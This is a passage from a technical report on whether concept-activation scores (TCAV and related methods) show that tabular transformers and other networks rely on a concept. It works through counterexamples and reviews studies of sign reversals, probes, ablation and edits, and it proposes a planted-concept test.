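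The method also assumes that the example rows are independent of each other and of the rows being scored. Repeated records for one customer violate this assumption. So does using the same high earners to fit the direction and compute the score, which analysts may be tempted to do when a table is small. They can at least measure how much the score varies by resampling whole customers and refitting the direction each time.

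### Retraining a heart-rhythm model

None of this covers retraining the model. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, using a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. They used 84 recordings, each about a day long and divided into ten-second windows. The first model had an AUROC of 0.976 on new patients.

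The concepts were irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal beats and the distance to a change of rhythm. For each concept at each of three depths, the researchers fitted 200 directions to different samples of windows and compared the scores with those from randomly labelled windows. Because the concepts are more common during atrial fibrillation, they then refitted every direction using only windows without it. This changed three of the nine results: one reversed, one became significant and one stopped being significant.

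Even within the first model, the direction of the effect depended on the layer. After the correction for atrial fibrillation, irregular timing raised the output at the early and final layers but lowered it at the middle layer, so an analyst who looked at only one layer could have reached either conclusion.

The researchers then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. A result counted as replicated if it was significant in the same direction in all five models. It counted as reversed if it was significant in the original model and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other. The table lists the original model first and puts results that were not significant in brackets.

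| Concept | Depth | Direction in the five models | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | +, +, +, +, + | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | −, −, +, +, (+) | Reversed |
| Irregular timing | Final | +, (−), +, (−), + | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | +, +, +, +, + | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | −, −, +, +, + | Reversed |
| Abnormal beats | Final | +, (−), +, +, + | Inconclusive |
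| Distance to rhythm change | Early | +, −, −, −, + | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | (−), −, −, −, − | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | −, (+), −, +, + | Reversed |

Jennah and colleagues report three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. One of the replications, distance to a rhythm change, doesn't meet their own rule because it was not significant at the middle depth in the first model. Under that rule, there were two replications and three inconclusive results. All four reversals still count if a reversal requires at least two models to differ from the first.

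The scores were not pure noise, since three of the nine combinations had the same sign in all five models, whereas random signs would produce about 0.6 such combinations on average. Some of the sign reversals may also be small. With 200 directions per model, even a score close to the baseline can be highly significant, and the published comparison of the five models lists only the signs of the scores.

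It is also unclear whether the scores or the models were unstable. Two equally accurate networks can use irregular timing differently, and a good score should then differ between them. To find out, the researchers would have had to alter the heartbeats in the recordings and check whether each model's predictions changed in the direction of its score.

This is a single study of one architecture, one dataset and five training runs, so it can't show how often scores reverse in general. It does show that a significant score can change sign after retraining, even when corrected for the most obvious confounder. That matters for FT-Transformer, because the analyst trains it from scratch on each table. No published study has measured how its scores vary between runs, but retraining it on a small table usually takes little compute. As with different contexts, the analyst should compare the scores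 across runs, not the direction vectors.

### What varies in a pre-trained model

Two analysts who download the same TabPFN checkpoint have identical weights, so variation between training runs doesn't affect their scores. That variation returns when they move to a new version, which is effectively another training run and often has a different architecture. The choice of layer and example rows still matters just as much.

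The labelled context rows, the column order, the preprocessing and the choice of ensemble members take the place of retraining. No published study has measured how much concept scores vary with any of them, but the usual formula for nested samples shows how to divide the work. Suppose an analyst draws $B$ independent contexts and fits $r$ directions from independent examples within each. If $V_{\text{context}}$ is the variance between contexts and $V_{\text{direction}}$ the variance between directions within a context, the average score has variance

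$$\frac{V_{\text{context}}}{B} + \frac{V_{\text{direction}}}{B\,r}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that scores have a variance of 0.04 between contexts and 0.02 between directions fitted in the same context. Fitting 100 directions in one context gives an average score with a variance of 0.0402, almost all of it from the context. Fitting 10 directions in each of 10 contexts also takes 100 fits but reduces the variance to 0.0042. The second design takes more computation because each new context requires fresh activations and gradients, but the first can't show that the context matters.

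Which variation to include depends on the question. If a bank always uses the same context, column order and ensemble members, an audit should keep them fixed because they are part of the bank's system. If the bank refreshes its labelled rows every month, last month's score may no longer apply, and the variance between contexts indicates how much the score could have changed.

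## Does a high score show that the model relies on the concept?

A concept score can beat every random baseline and stay the same after retraining even though the model makes no use of the concept. For "doctorate" and the income model, three claims are easy to confuse:

- A probe can tell from the activation whether a person has a doctorate.
- The high-income logit changes as the activation moves along the doctorate direction.
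- The model relies on the doctorate, so its prediction would change if the doctorate changed and everything else relevant stayed the same.

Probes test the first claim and concept scores test the second, but a bank or a regulator usually wants to know whether the third is true. Two small examples, worked out for this report, show that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

### A score of 1 for a column the model ignores

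Suppose a table has two columns, education ($x_1$) and job seniority ($x_2$). Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The activation is the pair $(x_1, x_2)$, and the model outputs $x_2$, so it ignores education. The concept is "above-average education", or $x_1 > 0$.

People with the concept have an average $x_1$ of 0.80, and people without it have an average of −0.80. Because of the correlation, the averages of $x_2$ are 0.64 and −0.64. The difference of means is therefore

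$$\mu_P - \mu_N = (1.60,\ 1.28) \propto (1,\ 0.8)$$

Scaled to length 1, the concept vector is about (0.78, 0.62). The output's gradient is (0, 1) for every row, so every sensitivity is 0.62 and the TCAV score is 1. A probe can also detect the concept perfectly from the sign of the activation's first entry. Yet changing anyone's education would not change the output.

The result is different with a classifier, because the line $x_1 = 0$ separates the two groups without error. The classifier direction is therefore (1, 0), and the sensitivity is 0. In practice, a direction fitted to a sample will have a small positive or negative second entry, so chance will determine whether the TCAV score is 0 or 1.

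Both directions give correct results, but they measure different things. The difference of means compares a typical person with above-average education to a typical person without it, letting seniority differ as much as it usually does between them. Because the head is affine, the sensitivity without scaling equals the gap between the two groups' average outputs, which is 1.28. The classifier direction changes education while holding seniority fixed, which is the comparison needed to judge whether the model relies on education.

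The classifier gets this right only because the activation contains an exact copy of $x_1$. Suppose instead that the network stores education imprecisely, as $x_1$ plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. Seniority then provides extra evidence about education, and the best linear classifier uses it. Its direction becomes

$$v \propto (1 - 0.8^2,\ 0.8\,s^2)$$

With $s^2 = 0.45$, both entries are equal and every sensitivity is 0.71, while the difference of means still gives 0.62. The model still ignores education, but both methods now give a score of 1, so their agreement is not evidence that the model relies on the concept. Tokens in the later layers of a tabular transformer mix information from many columns, so they are probably closer to this noisy case than to the clean one.

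### A score of 0.5 for a column that decides every prediction

Now let the two columns be independent, and let the class-1 logit be $-x_1 x_2$. The model predicts class 1 when the columns have opposite signs, which is the rule in Pendyala and Choi's XOR table. The concept is again $x_1 > 0$, a single-column condition that their experiment did not include.

Both methods give the direction (1, 0), so the sensitivity is $-x_2$. Among class-1 rows, $x_2$ is positive as often as it is negative, so the TCAV score is 0.5 and the mean sensitivity is 0. An analyst would normally take this to mean no consistent effect. But reversing the sign of $x_1$ reverses every prediction. For example, changing the row (1.5, −1) to (−1.5, −1) changes the logit from 1.5 to −1.5 and the probability of class 1 from 82% to 18%.

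Comparing the score with the scores of random directions doesn't help, because every direction in this layer scores 0.5. For each class-1 row $(x_1, x_2)$, the row $(-x_1, -x_2)$ is also in class 1 and equally common, and its sensitivity has the opposite sign.

However, the average absolute sensitivity is 0.80, so the output clearly responds to the direction. Splitting class 1 by whether the concept is present also shows this, because the sensitivity is positive for every row with the concept and negative for every row without it. Real tables could easily contain such interactions, for example if a large loan is a bad sign for low earners but a good one for high earners.

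The result can be even more misleading at a different layer. Gupta and colleagues found that the middle layers of TabPFN v2 computed the product of two columns. The table shows what happens if our model stores such a product and outputs the negative of the stored value.

| Activation | Accuracy of the best probe for $x_1 > 0$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2)$, before the product | 100% | 0.5 |
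| $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$ | 100% | 0 or 1, by chance |
| $x_1x_2$ alone | 50% | 0 or 1, by chance |

The model relies on $x_1$ equally in all three cases. In the second case, the network has already computed the product, so a step along the concept direction changes the stored value of $x_1$ but not the stored product. The remaining sensitivity comes from sampling error in the fitted direction. In the third case, even a probe can't decode $x_1$, so failing to decode a concept at one layer doesn't show that the model ignores it.

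Saturation, where the output has levelled off, is another cause of false negatives. Consider an activation with a single number $a$ and the head

$$h(a) = \mathrm{relu}(a) - \mathrm{relu}(a - 1)$$

This output is 0 for negative $a$, rises to 1 as $a$ increases, and then stays there. If people without the concept have $a = -1$ and people with it have $a = 2$, the concept raises the output from 0 to 1. But the gradient is zero at both points, so the TCAV score and the mean sensitivity are both 0. TabPFN-3's clipped logits also have zero gradients, so these scores can miss an effect there for the same reason.

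### How unrelated noise turns the classifier direction

In the education example, the difference of means erred because seniority is correlated with education. When noise is unrelated to the concept, the classifier is more likely to err. Pahde and colleagues demonstrate this using activations with two entries, where the concept adds 1 to the first. Each entry also contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a further random disturbance moves the activation along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$.

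The true concept direction is (1, 0). The difference of means recovers it, because the noise averages out. A classifier instead uses the second entry to cancel some of the noise in the first. For a fixed response to the concept, the weights with the least noise are proportional to

$$\left(1,\ -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this gives (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees from the concept direction.

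The paper's next example is a linear model with gradient (1, −1) and a concept direction of (1, 1). The two are perpendicular, so the concept has no effect. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of zero, but the classifier's result depends on the angle of the noise. With the same noise values as before, the classifier gives a sensitivity with a magnitude of about 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.41. Every row has the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0 or 1 even though the concept has no effect.

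The scale of the activations can cause a similar error. Pahde and colleagues prove that if one entry of the activation becomes 1,000 times larger, its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. If the first entry grew this much, a direction of (1, 0.1) would become (0.001, 0.1), even though the concept's effect on that entry had grown. The difference of means grows with the entry instead.

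To test real networks, Pahde and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird pictures. Each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts are random. A network must use the defining part to classify the birds well, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. They report the distance $|\mathrm{TCAV} - 0.5|$, which can be at most 0.5.

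For the image networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means reached that maximum, but the classifier directions did not. Most of the classifiers recognised the concepts in new pictures with more than 90% accuracy, but their directions were still worse for measuring sensitivity.

All methods reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this network's sensitivity spreads over the whole image, which makes noise less important. A simpler explanation is possible if they read the activation after the last block. Only average pooling and a linear layer would then remain, so even a random direction would reach 0.5. The measure also ignores the sign, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1.

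The FunnyBirds results are good evidence against classifier directions when the noise is unrelated to the concept. They can't rule out the error in the education example, because the birds' parts are chosen at random and a concept therefore has little correlation with the rest of the bird. Separating correlated concepts is usually the harder problem in tables, and Pahde and colleagues list it as future work.

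### Accurate probes that learn something else

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied correlated features directly. They trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image network. For each kind, they collected pictures in which the classifier wrongly detected the object. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without the object.

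The second classifier for "horse" had never received a picture of a horse. Such classifiers were still right about the real concepts 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the standard ones. The directions from the two kinds of classifier for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

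Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the standard classifiers depend heavily on features that merely accompany the object. This may be true, but the similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes partly from how the researchers chose the pictures. They selected false positives, which are pictures whose activations lie far along the original direction. A classifier trained on these pictures would tend to recover that direction even if the direction represented only horses.

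Their second test is more convincing. They kept each object but replaced its background with a random picture, then measured the same probes' accuracy again. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Direction | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The probes had apparently relied mostly on the background. Some of the drop may be due to the pictures being unnatural, since even the probe fitted to outlines did poorly on them. Still, the difference of means did no better than the classifier, so the advantage it had on FunnyBirds doesn't extend to correlated features.

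More examples didn't help the difference of means either, whereas the classifiers kept improving. The paper's explanation also applies to tables. If 99 of 100 people with doctorates are in senior jobs, one exception hardly changes their average seniority, but a classifier can adjust its weights to get the exception right. This complicates the earlier argument that the difference of means is preferable because it is stable, since with correlated columns it can converge quickly on a direction that mixes several concepts.

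### Entangled concepts and contradictory layers

Nicolson and colleagues show how such a mixture affects the score. They trained networks on artificial pictures to recognise striped triangles, among other classes. When colour and shape were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In another version of the data, where red shapes were always triangles but triangles could also have other colours, "red" scored high as well.

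Of the 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of those correctly. The researchers infer that it probably didn't use red. The result shows that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but red may still have raised the logit slightly. Ruling that out would take a direct test.

Concepts that exclude each other can become entangled too. Nicolson and colleagues found that the direction for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". The same could happen with a column such as marital status. Suppose a table has equal numbers of married, single and divorced people, and a model lowers its output by 1 for divorced people only. With one entry per category, the difference of means for "married" is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the sensitivity before scaling is 0.5. "Married" therefore scores 1, although the model treats married and single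 people identically. Whether the model relies on "married" depends on the alternative, because changing a person from married to divorced affects the output but changing them to single does not.

The same study measured how consistent the scores are across layers. For each pair of concept and class, the researchers counted the layers with scores above and below the average for random directions. The measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 on the artificial pictures and 0.868 for a network trained on photographs, so on average about 92% and 93% of layers, respectively, were on the majority side.

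Despite those averages, the measure was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases on the artificial pictures and 14% on the photographs, meaning at least a quarter of the layers differed from the majority. The concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though its classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer.

Sensitivity scores can legitimately differ between layers, but the model's reliance on a concept doesn't depend on which layer is measured. Changing someone's education has a single effect on the final output, whichever layer the analyst reads. If two layers give scores with opposite signs for the same concept and rows, at least one score is a poor guide to that effect.

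Agreement between layers isn't enough either, even when the scores look plausible. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and scored it on features that doctors look for. Many of the scores were consistent across layers and medically sensible, with irregular features counting towards cancer. But with random pictures for comparison, the concept classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using pictures without the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the directions for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then became unusually similar. The researchers suspect that the shared comparison pictures caused this, and concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful.

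### What defenders of the scores can answer

Defenders can reply that TCAV was designed to test a hypothesis about a model, not to prove reliance in a single step. Nicolson and colleagues write that the problems they found "do not imply that CAVs should not be used". They used one of these problems to test whether a network treated the same pattern differently depending on its position, fitting separate directions for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand directions scored high, while the right-hand ones often didn't differ from the random baseline. The two concepts are so similar that many irrelevant features should affect both, so comparing their scores is more informative than looking at either one alone.

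A score supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In the education example, a score of 1 is evidence against the examples being unrelated to the output. But the score would be 1 whether the model used only education or only seniority, so someone who thought these two explanations equally likely before computing it should still think so afterwards. Similarly, a score of 0.5 does not distinguish "no effect" from "an effect that changes sign between rows".

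Some evidence suggests that imperfect directions still capture part of the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" on all 1,000 classes of their image network. Sensitivities were positive about 70% of the time for dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes, whichever way they fitted the direction. However, several late layers showed no clear increase for dogs, and dog pictures probably share other features besides the dogs.

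Another reply is that better directions remove some of the errors. Pahde and colleagues tested this by adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, so networks trained on it learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then continued training with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction. On pictures that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 69% when the direction was computed as the difference of means, but to at most 37% when it came from a classifier. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with the difference of means and to 72% with logistic regression.

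So a better direction can be useful in practice, although the advantage was small in the transformer. The researchers had planted the timestamp and already knew that the networks used it, but we don't know whether the model relies on "doctorate".

The table sets out which objections each reply answers.

| Objection | Treating the score as a hypothesis test | Using a better direction |
|---|---|---|
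| Meaningless examples also produce scores | Answers it, given a sound baseline | Does not answer it |
| Unrelated noise turns the direction | Does not answer it | The difference of means largely answers it |
| A correlated feature causes the score | Helps only if the rival explanation predicts a different score | A classifier helps if the activation represents the concept cleanly |
| The effect changes sign between rows | Helps if the analyst tests the subgroups separately | Does not answer it |
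| The output is saturated | Does not answer it | Does not answer it |
| Layers contradict each other | Does not answer it | Does not answer it in general |

No choice of direction can separate two concepts that always occur together, like "red" and "triangle" in the dataset where every red shape is a triangle and every triangle is red. Only examples that have one without the other can show which one the model uses.

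## What further tests would show reliance?

An analyst can test whether the income model relies on the doctorate by changing the doctorate in a row and running the model again. In a table this often means editing one or two cells, whereas in a photograph it means redrawing part of the picture. Edited rows can also separate the effect of education from that of seniority when the two usually occur together in the data.

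### Editing the table

Let $x^{C=1}$ and $x^{C=0}$ be two versions of a row, with and without the concept and otherwise identical. If $F_k$ is the whole model's output for class $k$, the effect of the concept on that row is

$$\Delta_C(x) = F_k(x^{C=1}) - F_k(x^{C=0})$$

In the model that outputs job seniority ($x_2$) and ignores education ($x_1$), editing $x_1$ has an effect of 0 on every row, although the TCAV score for the same concept was 1. In the model with logit $-x_1x_2$, the effects of reversing the sign of $x_1$ average 0, but their average absolute value is 1.27, so the analyst should report both averages.

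Editing one column can give a misleading result if another column holds the same information. Adult records education as both a category and a number, so if the model uses only the number, editing the category will make education seem irrelevant. In TabPFN-2.5, an edit can also make education seem relevant when the model ignores it, because the output may move slightly if the row-fingerprint column changes with the edited cell. Editing a column known to be irrelevant shows how large this effect is.

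Edits can also produce rows that could never occur, such as a husband whose sex is "female". Correlated features produce less obvious cases. In the education example, a typical person with $x_1 = 1.5$ has a seniority of 1.2. Changing $x_1$ to −1.5 puts that seniority four standard deviations above what the new education level would predict. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) warn in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an earlier demonstration in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Smaller edits are safer, such as changing a master's degree to a doctorate in occupations where both are common.

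The analyst also has to decide which other columns to hold fixed when changing education. Holding occupation fixed measures the model's direct use of the education columns. If occupation instead changes as it would for a real person with a doctorate, the test also captures the effect of education through occupation, but this requires a model of how education affects careers.

For a concept that no cell records, like "financially stretched", the analyst could change income, debts and late payments together, but the result would depend on the chosen combination. The analyst could instead match each stretched applicant with a real applicant who isn't stretched but is otherwise similar. This avoids impossible rows but leaves any unmatched differences in place.

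### Taking a larger step

When no edit is available, the analyst can change the activation instead. RCAV, the score that Pfau and colleagues proposed, replaces the gradient with a step of fixed length $\alpha$ along the concept direction $v$:

$$s(x) = p_k\big(f_l(x) + \alpha v\big) - p_k\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $v$ has length 1. They mostly used $\alpha = 10$. For tabular data, a natural choice of $\alpha$ is the gap between the two groups' average activations along $v$.

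A larger step can fix the saturation problem, but it doesn't help with correlated columns. In the levelled-off head from the previous section, the gradient was zero at both −1 and 2, but stepping from −1 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. In the education example, moving by the gap between the groups raises the output by 1.28, even though editing education has no effect.

Pfau and colleagues checked the score against the effect of editing images. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in a set of microscope images and trained a network on the result, so that it could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% and measured how much the prediction moved. The table gives the percentage of image pairs that each score ranked correctly. Guessing would average 50%.

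| Layer, from early to late | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

The paper's main comparison uses the layer in the first row, where TCAV did worst. In the other layers, TCAV did better than guessing but worse than RCAV.

Pfau and colleagues attribute the result to the gradient, which they say is a poor approximation even for small changes. Their figures make this doubtful. The average change in probability was 0.00002 for a step of 0.1, 0.0002 for a step of 1 and 0.002 for a step of 10, so it grew in proportion to the step, as it would for a linear function. The smallest step is close to a gradient, yet it ordered 81% of pairs correctly. Another possible cause is the use of cosine similarity, which is how they describe TCAV's sensitivity. This would discard the length of each image's gradient. The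 result is therefore weaker evidence against the mean sensitivity, which keeps that length.

RCAV ordered only 64% of pairs correctly on clothing pictures with planted textures, against 53% for TCAV. Pfau and colleagues compared activations before and after adding a texture and found that they moved differently in different pictures. They attribute the result to this variation, because no single direction could represent the texture. They also note that such before-and-after pairs would give the best possible concept direction, but that people can rarely make them for images.

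For tables, pairs are easy to make whenever a column records the concept. Averaging the change in activation over $n$ edited rows gives

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_l(x_i^{C=1}) - f_l(x_i^{C=0})\big)$$

In the education example, $\bar d$ points along (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly 0. By then the edits have already shown whether the model relies on the concept, but the direction can still help find the layers through which the effect passes.

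### Removing the direction

The analyst can also delete the concept from the activation and measure how much the output changes. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

$$a' = a - \big((a - \mu)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This sets every row to the same average value along $v$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. The plain projection, $a - (a \cdot v)v$, instead sets the value along $v$ to zero, which may be a value that no real row has.

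Removing a concept direction can detect effects that cancel in a TCAV score. For example, if the logit is $-x_1x_2$ and the direction is (1, 0), removal sets $x_1$ to 0. Every predicted probability then becomes 50%, including the one for the row (1.5, −1), which was 82%.

Removing a concept also gives misleading results if the analyst uses the wrong direction. In the education example, using the difference of means lowers the output for the row (1, 1) from 1 to 0.12, because the projection removes most of the seniority along with the education.

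One projection may also leave enough information for another classifier to detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeatedly fits a classifier and removes its direction. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) ran ten rounds on language models and found that classifiers did no better than chance after four or five. Each extra round can also remove information correlated with the concept, so the analyst should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

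Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests in general because it is unclear what value means "deleted" and because the resulting activation may be unrealistic. Copying the value along $v$ from another real row makes the choice of value less arbitrary, but the activation may still be unusual because it combines values from two rows. This copying is a narrow version of the activation patching that Gupta and colleagues used in TabPFN-2.5.

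### When removal changes little

A model can rely on a concept even if removing it changes the prediction only slightly. Suppose an analyst removes "doctorate" from FT-Transformer's CLS token after the second layer. The education column's token still contains it, so attention in the third layer can copy it back into the CLS token. To prevent this, the analyst has to remove the concept from every token and do so again at each later layer.

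Later layers can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Comparing two effects of disabling a component helps to detect it. The total effect is the change in output when the later layers can respond. The direct effect is the change when the later layers keep their values from the undamaged run. Suppose the output is $a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a later layer sets $b$ to 1 whenever $a$ is missing. Disabling $a$ then has a total effect of 0 but a direct effect of 1. If the output never depended on $a$, both effects would be 0, and the component would be redundant.

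Rezaei Balef and colleagues reported self-repair in tabular foundation models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured performance at every later layer with separately trained output steps. Performance often dropped just after the skipped layer and then recovered, except when they skipped the first layer. The recovery was especially clear in TabPFN v2.

A study from August 2026 disputes that interpretation, because a drop followed by a recovery doesn't separate the direct effect from the total effect. The researchers measured both on 15 binary classification datasets, replacing each layer's output with activations from other inputs. They then counted the combinations of layer and dataset that met their criteria:

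| Verdict | TabFM | Mitra | TabICL | LimiX-2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 78% | 44% | 41% | 16% |
| Repaired | 2% | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Neither | 20% | 54% | 59% | 73% |

Redundancy was therefore more common than repair in all four models. The study didn't include TabPFN, where Rezaei Balef and colleagues had found some of their clearest recoveries, so the question remains open for that family. Because of both redundancy and repair, a small change after disabling one layer doesn't show that the layer plays no part.

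Biloš and colleagues found that disabling any single in-context block of TabICLv2 lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but forcing all twelve blocks to spread their attention evenly over the rows lowered it by 29 points. The two interventions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but testing blocks one at a time clearly understated their joint role. In TabPFN v2, by contrast, spreading attention evenly at layer 9 alone lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the level of always guessing the most common class.

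Removal can also overstate how much a model relies on what was removed. When Biloš and colleagues disabled TabICLv2's column compression, final accuracy fell by 28 points, although most of the class information survived. Part of the drop occurred because the later layers received activations they couldn't use.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

Abraham and colleagues made the most direct comparison between concept scores and the effects of real edits. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals. When an edit turned the food from bad to good, the rating predicted by BERT, a language model, rose by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 0.75 for noise.

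They then used several methods to predict how each edit would change the probability of each of the five star ratings. The table gives three average errors for BERT. Total error combines the errors in direction and size. For direction, 0 means exactly right, 1 means unrelated and 2 means opposite.

| Method | Total error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
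| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Regression on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| A similar real review with the new opinion | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

TCAV did no better than guessing on direction and worse than guessing on size. The simple method in the last row did best on size and nearly best on direction, which is encouraging for matched rows in tabular data. INLP's success was less reliable, because its direction error was also 1.00 for GPT-2, another language model.

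The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage that the reported numbers don't show. Abraham and colleagues used each text's sensitivities instead of the fraction of positive ones, and did not give the method the direction of the edit. A sensitivity towards "good food" has the same sign whether the edit improves the food or makes it worse. If both kinds of edit are equally common and the gradients are similar, the direction errors average exactly 1, even for a perfect concept direction.

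The size error has a similar problem. A sensitivity is a rate per unit step in activation space, and that step need not be as large as the change made by editing a review. TCAV's total and size errors are nearly equal, as we would expect if its predicted changes were close to zero. This could also explain why TCAV's size error fell to 0.30, against 0.52 for guessing, when the model only had to tell good reviews from bad ones, a result that Abraham and colleagues found puzzling. Most edits hardly changed the model's predictions on that task, so predicting almost no change was often right.

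A fairer test would match the sign to the edit and compare only the order of the effects. *LIBERTy* (2026), a later benchmark for language models, includes such a measure. An explanation passes if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger measured effect. Analysts could apply the same rule to cell edits in a table.

Kumar and Ahuja's study, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, tests methods that automatically discover concepts in image models and give each one an importance. The researchers multiply the amount of each concept in the final activation by its importance, add the results and check whether the sum reproduces the model's output for every class. Their main error measure is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

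The first check of the measure used explanations of known quality. The model's own final weights gave an error of 0, and random importances gave 0.862. An older measure gave a perfect result in both cases because it ignored the importances. In a test of seven discovery methods on object classification, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method, ICE, reproduced the model's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. An explanation can therefore get the predicted class right and still misrepresent the rest of the output.

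These results don't apply directly to TCAV, which doesn't try to reconstruct the output. A concept can also help reconstruct the output even if the model doesn't rely on it. In the education example, the model doesn't use education, but education alone can account for 64% of the variance in the output because it has a correlation of 0.8 with seniority.

### A planted-concept test for tabular transformers

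Nobody appears to have compared concept scores with known effects in a tabular transformer. The test proposed below would do so. Its precedents are the images with planted contrast and Aßmann's study of ConTextTab, which used a task whose best possible algorithm is known exactly.

The analyst generates a table in which every column is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and $x_3$ is independent of both. Another 20 irrelevant columns give the random directions more room to vary. The label depends only on $x_1$:

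$$\Pr(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1}}$$

The analyst then trains an FT-Transformer on the table, or gives the labelled rows to a model like TabPFN as context. An ideal model would have a logit of $2x_1$, but a real one may still use $x_2$ a little. The correct score depends on what the model does, and the label formula is only a guide to that. Before computing the score, the analyst therefore has to edit the cells in small steps and confirm that only $x_1$ has a substantial effect.

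| Concept | Role | Effect of cell edits | Result a sound score should give | Difference of means in a simple case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$ | Used | Clearly positive | Mean sensitivity well above the null baseline | 1.56 |
| $x_2 > 0$ | Correlated but unused | About 0 | Mean sensitivity near 0 and within the baseline | 1.25 |
| $x_3 > 0$ | Irrelevant | About 0 | Mean sensitivity near 0 and within the baseline | 0 |

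The last column assumes an ideal model whose activation is a plain copy of the input columns. Directions from random sets of rows would have a mean sensitivity of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would pass as significant, and $x_2$, which the model does not use, would score 80% as high as $x_1$, which it does. A test with only $x_1$ and $x_3$ would miss this failure, as Pendyala and Choi's XOR test did.

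The analyst should repeat the test at correlations from 0 to 0.95 and with several training runs or contexts, using pass marks chosen in advance. This would show how high the correlation can be in a given model before a score fails the test. The analyst could then compare that limit with the correlations in a real table.

A second version of the table should keep the same rows but make the labels depend on $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. A score that measures reliance should be high for $x_2$ and near 0 for $x_1$. If it stays high for both, it is responding to the correlation between the columns. If $x_1$ scores higher in both versions, the difference probably comes from how the model stores the two columns, since $x_1$ affects the predictions only in the first version.
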